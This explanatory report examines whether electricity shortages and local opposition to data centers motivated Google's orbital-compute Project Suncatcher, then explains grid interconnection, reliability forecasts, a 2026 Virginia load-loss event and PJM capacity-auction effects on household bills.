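# Electricity Shortages and Local Opposition to Data Centers as Reasons for Google's Project Suncatcher

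## Google's September 2026 announcement and the pressures reporters tied to it

Project Suncatcher is a Google research project on running AI in orbit, on solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips. Google unveiled the project in November 2025, announced its first test satellite on 24 September 2026 and launched the satellite on 1 October. Several reporters discussed the news alongside two problems that AI companies face on the ground. AI computing needs more electricity than power grids can readily supply, and people in many American communities are fighting to keep data centers out.

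Those buildings are data centers, which are buildings or campuses full of computers. The ones at issue here mostly train AI models or run them to answer users' requests. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, says communities push back because the sites, which can span several football fields, need immense amounts of electricity and water. Engineers usually describe a site's size by its power, since electricity limits how many chips it can run. They measure the biggest sites in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Large AI campuses in the main US markets now need gigawatts of power, according to *Google and SpaceX Push Orbital Data Centers Forward*, an article in the real estate trade publication CRE Daily.

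The chips on Google's satellite are Tensor Processing Units, or TPUs. Google designed them for machine learning, which consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and uses them in its data centers on Earth. Running such chips on solar-powered satellites is called orbital compute.

The attraction of orbit is more sunlight. A solar panel on the ground produces nothing at night and, as Semafor noted when Google unveiled the project, much less in winter. A satellite can avoid both losses in a dawn-dusk orbit, a low orbit over the line between day and night, where the Sun is almost always in view. Google estimates that a panel there can produce up to eight times as much energy per year as one at a middle latitude on Earth. That estimate is plausible, because a surface facing the Sun above the atmosphere constantly receives about 1,360 watts per square meter. One-eighth of that is 170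 watts, which is about the year-round average on the ground at a temperate site, after accounting for night, cloud and low winter sun. Steady light also means the satellite doesn't need the heavy batteries that an orbit with long dark periods would require.

### From the unveiling to the launch

Suncatcher came out of Paradigms of Intelligence, a Google research team, and Travis Beals, a senior director there, leads it. Before announcing the project, the team had to persuade Google's executives. In *Google's "Suncatcher" announced*, the designer Stewart Smith (2025) recalled making interactive, physically accurate visualizations for a pitch to executives including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the co-founder Sergey Brin. Smith's account concerns the visualizations more than the argument for the project, so it doesn't show whether anyone at the pitch raised power shortages or local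 opposition.

*Meet Project Suncatcher, a research moonshot* (2025), published on 4 November, compared the project with Google's earlier work on autonomous vehicles and quantum computing. Google uses "moonshot" to mean a long-range project that may fail, and Beals told Semafor that "there's no certainty." The team released a research paper at the same time, covering the design and control of satellite groups, communication between the satellites, and early results from exposing TPUs to radiation. As the next step, Google planned to put two prototypes in orbit by early 2027 with Planet, a company that takes images of the Earth from its own satellites.

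In *Behind Project Suncatcher, our moonshot to put AI in space*, Beals (2026) announced on 24 September that one prototype would launch alone the following week. The two test satellites already planned are still due in 2027, bringing the total to three. Beals wrote that "some things can only be tested in space," but the team had already done what it could on the ground, as Korolov (2026) reported in *Google’s first prototype satellite is going up*. The TPUs withstood the vibration and acceleration of a launch, and a larger dose of radiation than they would receive in five years of flight. The team also ran the cooling system in a thermal vacuum chamber, which imitates the airlessness and temperatures of space.

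The satellite launched from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California on 1 October aboard a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket. The flight, Transporter-18, was a rideshare carrying several customers' satellites. The trip to low orbit takes about ten minutes and subjects a spacecraft to up to ten times the force of gravity, according to *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026). Google confirmed the launch the same day in a short notice, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026).

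The prototype is about as big as a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. Haslam (2026), in *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs*, put its solar power at 1,000 watts. It would take a million such satellites to match the power of a one-gigawatt campus. The headline of Bonk (2026), *Google is sending a teensy-tiny AI data center to space*, also emphasizes the prototype's small size.

In orbit, the TPUs answer simple queries using Gemma, a Google AI model that anyone can download. They run for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat, according to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). On Earth, air or water carries heat away from a chip, but a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. Pipes on the prototype move heat from the chips to radiators, which Beals told NPR are among its heaviest parts. Extra weight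 raises the price of a launch. Brandon Lucia, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, said in the same report that more computing means more heat in a confined space. Longer runs would therefore need more cooling and more mass.

Beals called the flight "a very minimal test" of whether the chips can run in space, and the team hopes to keep the satellite working for a year. Within a month, the satellite was running Gemma 4 and had produced a haiku about being in orbit, according to Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch story of 30 October.

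The two satellites of 2027 will test a laser link between them, which a single satellite could not do. A large AI job runs on many chips that must constantly exchange results. Google eventually wants dozens of TPUs on each satellite and whole clusters of satellites working as one data center. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the clusters would fly extremely close together to shorten the delay between them. It also reported that Google thinks launch prices must fall from about $1,000 per kilogram to $200 before the idea begins to make sense.

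### The reasons Google gave

Google's representatives have mostly explained the project by citing the Sun's energy. The short 2025 announcement described harnessing "the full power of the Sun" and did not mention power grids, water or neighbors. Beals (2025) wrote in a longer post that day, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, that the Sun emits more than 100 trillion times the electricity humanity produces. Pichai also gave the Sun's energy as the reason in a Fox News interview that December, which Rogelberg (2026) quoted in *Fortune*. On the day of the launch, Beals told NPR that every other source humanity has tapped amounts to a tiny fraction of a percent of the solar system's power, and that the project is in some sense about "the best way to use solar power to run AI compute."

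The 100 trillion figure is correct but adds little to the argument, because the sunlight that reaches Earth is already thousands of times humanity's electricity use and can be collected without rockets. Each solar panel produces more energy in orbit than on the ground, and its output does not stop at night. These engineering advantages would remain even if every grid on Earth had electricity to spare.

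*Google's Project Suncatcher*, a blog post from the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc, quotes two further reasons Beals gave in 2025. One was growth: "space may be the best place to scale AI compute." The other was that the approach "minimizes impact on terrestrial resources," the closest Google came to mentioning the electricity shortages and local opposition in the news. "Resources" could cover electricity, land and water, but the phrase is about the harm data centers might do to the Earth. Beals did not say here that Google cannot get enough power or that towns are turning it away. A company might well choose gentler wording for the same underlying problem, but the wording alone does not show whether Google did so.

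At Google's developer conference in May 2026, Pichai said that demand for AI services exceeded supply, and that he expected the company's capital spending for the year to reach $180 billion to $190 billion, more than six times the figure for 2022. NPR put these remarks near the top of its launch story, as background to the demand for data centers. The remarks show that Google wants much more computing than it has, but they don't establish whether it is short of chips, buildings or electricity.

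### What reporters added

Coverage of the announcement mentioned electricity supply from the start, but did not always connect it to Google. Reuters' *Google Plans First Test of AI Chips in Space Under Project Suncatcher* (2026) described Google's project as research into whether space could host large-scale AI computing. It then said that SpaceX and the startup Starcloud want near-continuous sunlight and also hope to "sidestep terrestrial constraints on electricity supplies." Reuters did not attribute that motive to Google, though a reader could easily assume it did. The distinction matters because the three companies are in different positions. SpaceX owns the rockets and expects to begin deploying AI satellites as early as 2028. Starcloud is a venture-backed space data center startup that put an Nvidia AI chip in orbit in November 2025. Google runs a large fleet of data centers on Earth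 and would keep most of its computing there for a long time even if Suncatcher went well.

Other writers did attribute a purpose to Google. Rogelberg said the project aimed to find more efficient ways to power "energy-guzzling data centers." Korolov said it aimed to use the unlimited sunlight of space and minimize the impact of data centers on Earth, which closely follows Beals's own phrases from 2025. CRE Daily went furthest, listing grid constraints, water concerns and permitting delays, and calling orbit a "long-term workaround" that promoters increasingly pitch. This fairly describes how the industry sells the idea, but it is weak evidence of why Google began its own project because CRE Daily was writing about orbital infrastructure in general.

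Local opposition appeared chiefly in the way reporters framed the launch. *Google is firing the first salvo in a brewing race* (Wattles, 2026), published by CNN on 1 October, opens with rural communities across the United States and their "intensifying battles" to keep AI data centers out. John Ruwitch of NPR wrote that opposition to power-hungry data centers is growing and that Google is among a handful of companies with plans for orbit, "where there is virtually unlimited free energy and no protesters." That wording is Ruwitch's own, and Beals's remarks in the story concern sunlight, cost, cooling and which jobs belong in space. Ruwitch also begins the sentence with "At a time when," which links the opposition and the plans in time without claiming that one produced the other.

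The opposition to data centers is real. Ruwitch linked the word "growing" to an NPR article published ten days earlier, *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026), which described a dispute that had become a fault line in American communities "with striking speed" and cut across political parties. *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (Cawley, 2026), published four days after the launch, reported a survey result that nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose new facilities. *Kevin O'Leary agrees to cut the Stratos data center's size in half* (Thurgood, 2026) reported that the investor agreed in June to halve the planned Utah facility after a public backlash and a demand from the president of the state senate. However, Stratos is not a Google project and the national survey measures opinion of data centers in general, so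 neither bears directly on a decision inside Google.

Google's retreat in Utah cannot have prompted Suncatcher, because Pichai and Brin heard the pitch before November 2025, at least seven months earlier. Nor can the project relieve a shortage in 2026, since Beals told NPR that he does not expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than computing on Earth within five years. Longer-term concerns could still have influenced the project. Executives who expect grids and towns to become harder to deal with through the 2030s have a motive to fund research now, whatever reasons they give publicly. On this evidence, electricity looks like the likelier of the two pressures, since Google discusses energy, while only the reporters mention the protesters. It is still unclear whether power shortages and local opposition helped cause the project or are context that reporters added.

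## How data centers strain an electricity grid

Developers can build a data center faster than utilities can build the power plants and lines to serve it. The industry therefore tracks a site's time to power, the wait before a new data center can draw the electricity it needs. The wait is long partly because engineers have to size a grid for the hours of highest demand.

### Peak load and reserves

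Grids store little electricity, so power plants have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers are using at every moment, which is called the load. American generators spin in step and produce current that alternates 60 times a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When load exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and it rises when there is too much supply. A grid operator, the body that balances supply and demand across a region, monitors the frequency and tells plants to produce more or less. PJM Interconnection, the largest American operator, serves 67 million people between Washington and Chicago, according to *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026). When supply can't keep up with load, an operator cuts off some customers, because the falling frequency could otherwise shut down power plants and black out a whole region.

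Load varies widely over a year. In much of the United States it peaks on hot summer afternoons, and in some regions on very cold mornings. Planners need enough plants for those few hours, even though many of them sit idle for much of the year. They also need a reserve, since some plants will break down and the weather may be worse than expected. The usual American target is a reserve large enough that a shortage forces cutoffs on no more than one day in ten years.

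A large AI campus runs around the clock, so it adds its full load to peak demand, unlike an electric car that charges overnight. A campus drawing 1 GW needs that much dependable supply on the hottest day, plus a share of the grid's reserve capacity. It also draws about as much power as 800,000 American homes use on average, all at a single point on the network. The nearby lines and transformers must carry that load, and they can be too small even when the region has spare generating capacity.

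Data centers also cluster in particular regions. S&P Global (2026) forecast that their demand in Texas would grow by 35.9% in 2026, to 13.5 GW, and in Ohio by more than half, to 5.3 GW. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a PJM presentation that includes findings from the utility Dominion Energy, reports that data centers account for 27% of the previous record peak in Dominion's Virginia territory. One group of data centers in Loudoun County can draw more than 4.2 GW.

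### One gigawatt through interconnection

Interconnection is the set of studies, approvals and construction that a power plant or large customer needs before it can connect to the grid. A developer who wants 1 GW for a new campus would go through broadly the same sequence of steps at different utilities, although their rules differ.

The developer first applies to the local utility, giving the site, the date and the most power the campus might need. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, because they keep spare equipment and take parts of the site down for maintenance. The report describes this figure as poorly documented. On that estimate, the campus would average 500 megawatts (MW), but the utility must still plan for 1,000.

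Engineers then model the grid with the campus attached. They check whether any line would overload, whether voltage would stay within limits, and what would happen if an important line or plant failed at a bad moment. An AI campus raises extra questions about how quickly its load can rise and fall and how its equipment behaves during a disturbance. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, told PJM that PJM's rules did not specify requirements on either point.

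The study produces a list of required upgrades, which may include a new substation, several large transformers and a rebuilt line. The developer and the utility then sign an agreement on who pays and when service starts. A developer can finish a campus in about two years, but the upgrades can take longer because manufacturers build large transformers to order and a new high-voltage line needs a route, land and permits before construction can start.

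Delays to this work are common. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a nonprofit regulator that sets and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. According to its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), utilities had nearly 900 transmission projects under construction or planned for the next ten years, and at least 390 were running late. Siting and permitting problems were among the most common causes.

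The projects that supply the extra power have to wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. *PJM Reforms In Progress* (2026) describes a fast track that would study and connect up to ten large power projects a year, each within 36 months. Even this route could take a year longer than building the campus. The utility connects the site once enough of the upgrades are ready, often in stages, so that the data center can start using the first few hundred megawatts while construction continues elsewhere.

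In Texas, 22,909 MW of load had gone through the process for large customers at ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, but only a quarter of it (5,728 MW) was operating, according to ERCOT figures in conference presentations published by NERC (2026). Another 3,058 MW had permission to switch on but was not yet running, and 14,123 MW had only its planning studies approved. The totals include cryptocurrency mines and some industrial sites. They also cover a single moment, so they don't show how long any one project waited.

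Some developers avoid the queue by building their own power plants at the site. Many others apply to join the grid in more places than they intend to build, because they often can't tell which utility will be able to serve a campus first. If three utilities each receive a request for the same 1 GW campus and include it in their forecasts, the national total rises by 3 GW. Utilities usually keep applicants' names confidential, which makes the duplicates hard to count. Other developers apply before they have land, money or a tenant, because an early place in the queue is valuable.

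Planners try to filter these requests. Dominion Energy (2025) told PJM that a project should enter the near-term forecast only if it has a construction commitment or a service agreement, and proposed a third-party "reality-check" of data center requests. NERC likewise says its forecasts leave out speculative projects. Even so, after NERC collected its data in mid-2025, both PJM and ERCOT revised their forecasts because some large projects had slowed or failed to appear, while requests for later years kept growing. The region runs short of electricity if planners count too few requests, but other customers may pay for unneeded power plants if they count too many.

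### How much electricity data centers use

Counting chips gives an independent check on these requests, since a developer can file five applications for one campus but will buy only one set of chips. Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with Energy Department funding, started from shipments of servers and AI chips. They estimated how many machines were running each year, multiplied that number by the average power each one draws, and added the electricity for cooling and other equipment in the building.

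One study found that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, which is an average draw of about 74 GW. If data centers keep using half of their connection capacity, they would need 148 GW of connections by 2030, which means adding 17.4 GW every year.

The full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity. Each end of the range assumes that every uncertain factor pushes the total in the same direction, so neither is very likely. The largest uncertainty is how heavily the servers will be used. In the central case, AI servers answering users' requests run at 20% of their computing capacity in 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% increases the total to 782 TWh. Cutting the number of AI chips by 15%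 lowers it to 578 TWh.

Two features of the method raise the estimate. The central case counts all of the world's custom AI chips, including Google's TPUs, as going to American sites, though Google runs some of them abroad. The model also leaves out any new limits on grid power, so the estimate is what the chips would use if developers could plug them all in. A severe shortage of grid connections would make actual use lower.

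Other forecasts differ considerably. *Powering Intelligence 2026*, by EPRI, a research institute that works closely with utilities, projects that data centers will take 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. The range is 60% higher than in EPRI's previous scenarios. Smith and colleagues put EPRI's range at roughly 390 to 800 TWh, and noted that in early 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, had forecast only about 430 TWh. The highest of all these figures is more than twice the lowest. But the lowest is twice what data centers used in 2024, so the forecasters all expect a large increase and disagree about its size.

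Data centers worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, and their use will double by 2030, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026). Its companion piece, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), adds that delays in getting power and equipment have made the steepest near-term scenarios less likely, despite booming investment.

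Data centers are only part of the growth in demand, and sources disagree about how large a part. Bove (2026) reported in *Half of all new electricity demand in the U.S. last year* that they accounted for half of the increase in US electricity use in 2025. Smith and colleagues subtracted their own estimate of data center demand from NERC's forecast for the whole country, and calculated that data centers would account for a third of the increase from 2024 to 2030. That leaves a 24% rise in all other electricity use within six years, which looks high given that US electricity use barely grew for most of the 2010s. The utilities' figures in NERC's total may include some data centers that the chip shipments do not support. If so, the calculation understates data centers' share of the growth, and the national forecast is too high.

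### Where the reserves run short

To judge whether a region will have enough electricity, planners compare its expected peak load with the plants that should be available, since a national annual total can hide a shortage in one region on one afternoon. In its January 2026 assessment, NERC found that 13 of the 23 areas it studies in North America face a risk of inadequate supply within ten years. It expects the summer peak to rise by 224 GW over the decade, up from the 132 GW it forecast a year earlier, and new data centers account for most of the projected growth. Utility Dive reported that this would put the peak 24% above its 2025 level.

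High-risk areas include PJM, ERCOT, parts of the Pacific Northwest, and the central states served by the grid operator MISO. A NERC official told POWER Magazine that a high rating means an area misses its regulator's reserve target, or that its expected shortages exceed limits roughly equal to the one-day-in-ten-years standard. PJM's reserves fall below its target from 2029. Supply is part of the problem, because owners have announced or confirmed plans to retire more than 105 GW of plants over the decade. Solar panels and batteries make up two-thirds of the planned additions, and solar panels generate little power on dark winter mornings.

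A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator found that, in its worst case for 2030, PJM customers would lose power on more than 13 days a year (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). That is about 130 times the planning standard, which allows one-tenth of a day a year. This worst case mainly shows what would happen if data centers kept connecting and nobody responded. Regulators would almost certainly restrict new connections before tolerating such frequent outages.

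The consultancy Grid Strategies thinks NERC is too pessimistic. Its *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026) argues that NERC undercounts plants that are likely to connect, gives too little credit to power from neighboring regions, and relies on load forecasts that can be too high. According to the accompanying slides, *2025 LTRA Review*, every region could meet its summer peak in 2030 if all of these corrections were made and data centers needed much less power than expected. NERC's assessment supports some of this. NERC says it left out most plants from the new fast-track programs, that those plants would remove MISO's reserve shortfall if they arrive on time, and that lower load forecasts would shrink the shortages it projects. But the optimistic result depends on several conditions holding at once, and it concerns summer, whereas NERC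 expects winter peaks to grow even faster.

The grid has coped so far. NERC found no high-risk regions for the summer of 2026, though analysts in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) called this a reprieve rather than a fix. The outlook for the following winter also improved, although load was rising in 21 of 23 regions, according to *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (Skinner, 2026). Walton (2026) reported in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that the main worry was whether gas would reach power plants in extreme cold. *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (The Times Leader, 2026) reported that FERC also counted more generation than a year earlier but warned that data centers were narrowing the margin for error.

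For a company building a data center in 2026, the electricity shortage mostly means waiting for a grid connection. The shortage of power plants at peak hours is largely a forecast for the end of the decade, but it already affects what plants are paid for being available, and those payments affect household bills.

### When data centers drop off the grid

Data centers can also strain a grid by suddenly drawing much less power from it. Their computers are sensitive to changes in voltage, so most sites have batteries and backup generators. When protective equipment detects an abnormal voltage, it can switch the whole site to backup power within moments. This is harmless when one site does it, but a cluster of sites responding to the same disturbance can remove as much load from the grid as several cities use.

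On 22 July 2026 this happened in northern Virginia, on a larger scale than PJM had ever experienced. At 7:56 in the morning, a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled free of the sleeve holding it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. This caused a short circuit, a routine event for a grid, and protective equipment disconnected the line within one-twentieth of a second. Automatic switches then re-energized the line three times, as designed, in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so each attempt sent another disturbance through the nearby network.

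Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to their backup supplies. This raised the voltage on surrounding lines, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of load to drop off the grid. Load across the region fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, a drop slightly smaller than the sum of those two preliminary counts. PJM put the loss at about 3,800 MW, more than a fifth of the load in Dominion's territory. Power plants were suddenly producing more than customers were using, which raised the grid's frequency to 60.092 Hz.

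Operators ordered plants to reduce output and switched equipment to bring the voltage down. PJM was back within its limits in nine minutes (NERC's rules allow 30), and the data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. Nobody lost power because of the imbalance, but McLaughlin reported that customers in northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and odd noises from their refrigerators and air conditioners. Sensors as far away as Chicago picked up the disturbance.

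A bigger drop in demand could push voltage or frequency high enough to damage equipment or make power plants disconnect too, turning a surplus into a shortage. Earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, each removed about 1,500 MW of demand, so the size of these drops has more than doubled in two years. "This type of operation is unsustainable," said David Souder, who directs system operations at PJM, in an article on the operator's proposed remedy (PJM, 2026). PJM wants large computing sites to stay connected through routine faults, an ability engineers call ride-through.

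This problem looks easier to fix than a shortage of power plants. Many wind and solar farms used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of the settings on their electronics, and in 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines to prevent this. FERC ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for computing sites, including data centers, by the end of 2026, and both NERC and PJM sent FERC proposals in November, as Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*. NERC expected to leave minimum ride-through requirements until 2027.

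### Cutting back for a few hours

If the hours of greatest strain on the grid are rare, large customers could use less power during them. Records from two heat waves in July 2026 offer some support for this. According to ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that work with NERC, PJM called for extra generation on five days that month and had some customers reduce their use on two of them. On the evening of 2 July, PJM also warned large customers that they might have to switch to backup generators at 15 minutes' notice, but it never gave the order.

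Tyler Norris and three colleagues at Duke University made the best-known estimate of what such cuts could achieve, in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025). They examined hourly load in 22 large grid areas that together cover about 95% of the US peak. Average load in these areas is only a little over half of peak load. The researchers then modeled adding a constant new load to each area, with the new customers cutting back whenever total load would otherwise have exceeded the seasonal peaks the area had already served.

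On those terms, the country could add 76 GW of load if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity, which is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. In practice most of the cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours a year, and a typical one would last less than two hours. Giving up 0.5% would make room for 98 GW, and giving up 1% would make room for 126 GW. The Berkeley forecast implies that data centers' average draw will rise by about 52 GW between 2024 and 2030. In theory, then, small cuts could accommodate all of that growth without new power plants.

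The estimate is best read as an upper limit because several of its assumptions are generous. It leaves out transmission limits, which may prevent a region with spare power from sending it to Loudoun County. Such limits around Washington and Baltimore were part of the reason for PJM's warning on 2 July. The method also assumes that if the grid once met a seasonal peak, it can supply that much power at any hour of that season. But some of the plants that served past peaks will retire, and others close for maintenance in spring and fall, when demand is low. NERC already sees a risk of shortages in Saskatchewan in those seasons because of maintenance closures. Other customers will also want the same spare capacity.

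Long events are harder to handle than the average event. A cold spell can strain the grid for days, but batteries that cover a two-hour cut would run out long before then. Data center owners may also resist cutting their power use, because they have spent billions of dollars on chips that earn nothing while switched off, and many have promised customers uninterrupted service. Training a model is easier to pause than answering users' requests, so a site's flexibility depends on the work it does.

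Despite these doubts, grid operators have started to adopt the idea. PJM plans to make data centers cut back during periods of high demand unless they contract for new generation or join a special procurement of it, according to *PJM Reforms In Progress*. Texas lawmakers have authorized ERCOT to curtail new large loads to prevent an emergency. Google has signed contracts to use less electricity when the grid is strained. A developer that accepts such terms may be able to connect before all the new power plants are ready, but would still have to wait for the local lines.

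Data centers already have much of the equipment needed to reduce their demand on the grid. In July, their backup systems took nearly 4 GW off the grid without warning, but they could relieve a peak if operators gave notice and took sites off gradually. Skinner noted that in an emergency, grid operators can already ask the Energy Department for authority to order this. However, most backup generators burn diesel, and air-quality permits usually limit how long they can run, so they suit a few hot afternoons better than a week of bitter cold.

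## How data-center demand affects household electricity bills

A data center pays for the electricity it uses, but it can still raise other people's bills. PJM and some other grid operators run a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year. An extra gigawatt of demand can raise the price every plant receives in that auction. The data center may also need new lines and substations, and utilities recover much of that cost from all their customers. Under other conditions, a big new customer lowers everyone's rates by helping to pay for the existing grid.

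### How the auction spreads the cost

PJM runs the largest capacity market in the United States. It forecasts the peak load for a delivery year, which runs from June to May, and adds a reserve. Plant owners then offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. It pays every accepted plant the same price, set where supply meets demand, even if the owner would have taken far less. The utilities and retailers that serve homes pay for this capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

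The price is in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day. PJM bought 138,318 MW in its July 2026 auction, so each $1 increase in the price adds about $50 million to the annual cost. A 1 GW campus adds less than 1% to demand. But when PJM has already accepted nearly every plant on offer, as in that auction, a small increase in demand can raise the price sharply, and customers pay the higher price on all 138,318 MW.

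### PJM's auctions from 2024 to 2026

The prices and shortfalls below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimated the figures in the last column by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without data centers.

| Delivery year | Auction | Price per MW-day | PJM's estimate without the cap | Shortfall | Total cost | Due to data centers |
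|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | No temporary cap | None | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 (cap) | $388.57 | None | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 (cap) | $529.80 | 6,516 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 (cap) | $554.72 | 6,831 MW | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

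The price for 2024/25 had been only $28.92, and the auction cost $2.2 billion in total. The next one cost almost seven times as much. Utility Dive reported that prices were even higher in two zones, at $466.35 around Baltimore and $444.26 in Dominion's territory. Many of the data centers behind the increase did not exist yet. According to the monitor's analysis, quoted by RTO Insider, including forecast data centers raised the auction's total cost by 115%.

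PJM had also changed how it counted capacity for that auction, giving many plants less credit for the power they could supply when the grid was under strain. This reduced the capacity on offer, although it reduced the amount PJM needed to buy as well. Data centers were therefore not the only difference between the two auctions.

After an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, PJM put a temporary cap and floor on the price. All three auctions since then have ended at the cap, which varies slightly from year to year. In December 2025 PJM failed for the first time to buy enough capacity for the whole region. According to PJM (2025), data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the 5,250 MW increase in its load forecast. The July 2026 auction left a reserve of 14.7% against a target of 20%. A shortfall doesn't mean that blackouts will follow, as PJM (2026) pointed out, but it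 leaves operators with less spare capacity.

The cap has saved customers a great deal. PJM estimates that the July 2026 auction would have cost $29.7 billion without it. But PJM acknowledges that a cap can discourage investment in new plants, and new plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW in that auction. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey's utility regulator, gives two other reasons for investors' reluctance: they can't tell how many data centers will be built, and PJM keeps considering major changes to the market.

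The cap is the main reason the monitor's percentages for data centers fall each year. Data-center demand in PJM's forecast rose from 7,927 MW to 21,470 MW over the four auctions, while the cap held the total cost near $16 billion. The cost that the monitor does not attribute to data centers also rose, from $5.4 billion to $10.1 billion, so the market was tightening for other reasons too. Subtracting that $10.1 billion from PJM's estimate of the latest auction's cost without the cap would leave data centers responsible for about two-thirds of the total. This share is rough because it combines two different models.

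The monitor's method probably overstates the long-run effect of data centers. Without them, prices would have been lower, and some owners might have closed plants that are still running, which would have pushed prices back up. But those closures would have to have had a very large effect to overturn the main finding that data centers added billions of dollars to the cost of capacity.

### From an auction price to a monthly bill

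A household's share of this cost depends mainly on how much power it draws when regional demand peaks. Suppose a home draws 3 kilowatts (kW) on the hottest afternoon, with the air conditioning on. With the 20% reserve, it needs 3.6 kW of power plants. PJM credits the average plant with about 78% of its full output, so those plants count as 2.82 kW of capacity in the auction.

At $325 per megawatt-day, or 32.5 cents per kilowatt-day, the home's capacity charge would be 92 cents a day, or $28 a month. PJM bought only about 95% of the capacity it wanted, so the actual charge would be closer to $27. If data centers caused 38% of the cost, they account for about $10 a month of it. The calculation assumes the home's supplier buys all its capacity in the auction and passes on the price without a markup. At the 2024/25 price, the home's entire capacity charge would have been about $3 a month.

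That example applies to bills from June 2028, but customers are already paying similar amounts. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) estimates that data centers added $11.11 to the cost of each megawatt-hour (MWh) of wholesale power in the first half of 2026, through the capacity market alone. A home that uses 900 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month would pay $10 a month extra, which is about 6% of a $171 bill at 19 cents per kWh. Utility Dive (2026) reported figures through July that lower the effect to $10.48 per MWh, or a little over $9 a month for the same home. The estimates aren't independent, since they all rely on the monitor's calculation of what data centers caused.

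Many households are partly protected from higher auction prices because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts with them. A higher price raises these utilities' income as well as their costs, which is why PJM warns that customers will pay less than the $16.4 billion total. The effect also isn't nationwide. Texas has no capacity market, and in much of the Southeast utilities own their plants and charge what regulators allow. New demand can raise bills there when a utility has to build expensive plants, but it doesn't automatically raise the price paid to every existing plant.

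### Who pays for the wires

A utility recovers the cost of a new power line, plus a return for its investors, through its rates over decades. Regulators divide this cost among classes of customers, such as homes, shops and factories, often according to each class's share of peak load. A data center usually pays for equipment that serves it alone, but upgrades farther back in the network may serve many customers, and their cost is generally spread across all customers' rates. PJM also charges half the cost of its largest new lines to utilities across its region in proportion to their load, so households in New Jersey help pay for lines made necessary by data centers in Virginia.

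In 2025, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined these charges and found that customers in seven PJM states would pay more than $4 billion for data-center connections that utilities had planned in a single year, Utility Dive reported. These costs are added to bills gradually. PJM's transmission costs rose by 5.6% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the monitor's figures. That is about $1 a month for a home using 900 kWh, and data centers did not cause all of the increase.

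So far, power lines have cost households much less than the auctions have. But customers may pay for a line for 40 years, while an auction price lasts one year. If a data center closes early or never opens, the utility still has to pay for the line and collects the money from its other customers.

### When new load lowers rates

Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, because a power line costs about the same whether it is half full or nearly full. For example, a utility with $1 billion a year in fixed costs and annual sales of 20 million MWh would need to charge 5 cents per kWh to cover those costs. A data center with an average load of 500 MW would buy another 4.38 million MWh a year. If it paid the same rate as other customers, the charge would fall to 4.5 cents if serving it added $100 million a year in fixed costs, and rise to 5.3 cents if serving it added $300 million. The charge would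 stay at 5 cents if the added costs were $219 million.

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to see smaller price increases than states where it stagnated or fell. This is a correlation, and cheap power may attract large customers. The period also ended before June 2025, when PJM's higher capacity prices began to reach bills. The result is what one would expect in places with spare power plants and lines, but it is weak evidence about a region that has just failed twice to buy enough capacity.

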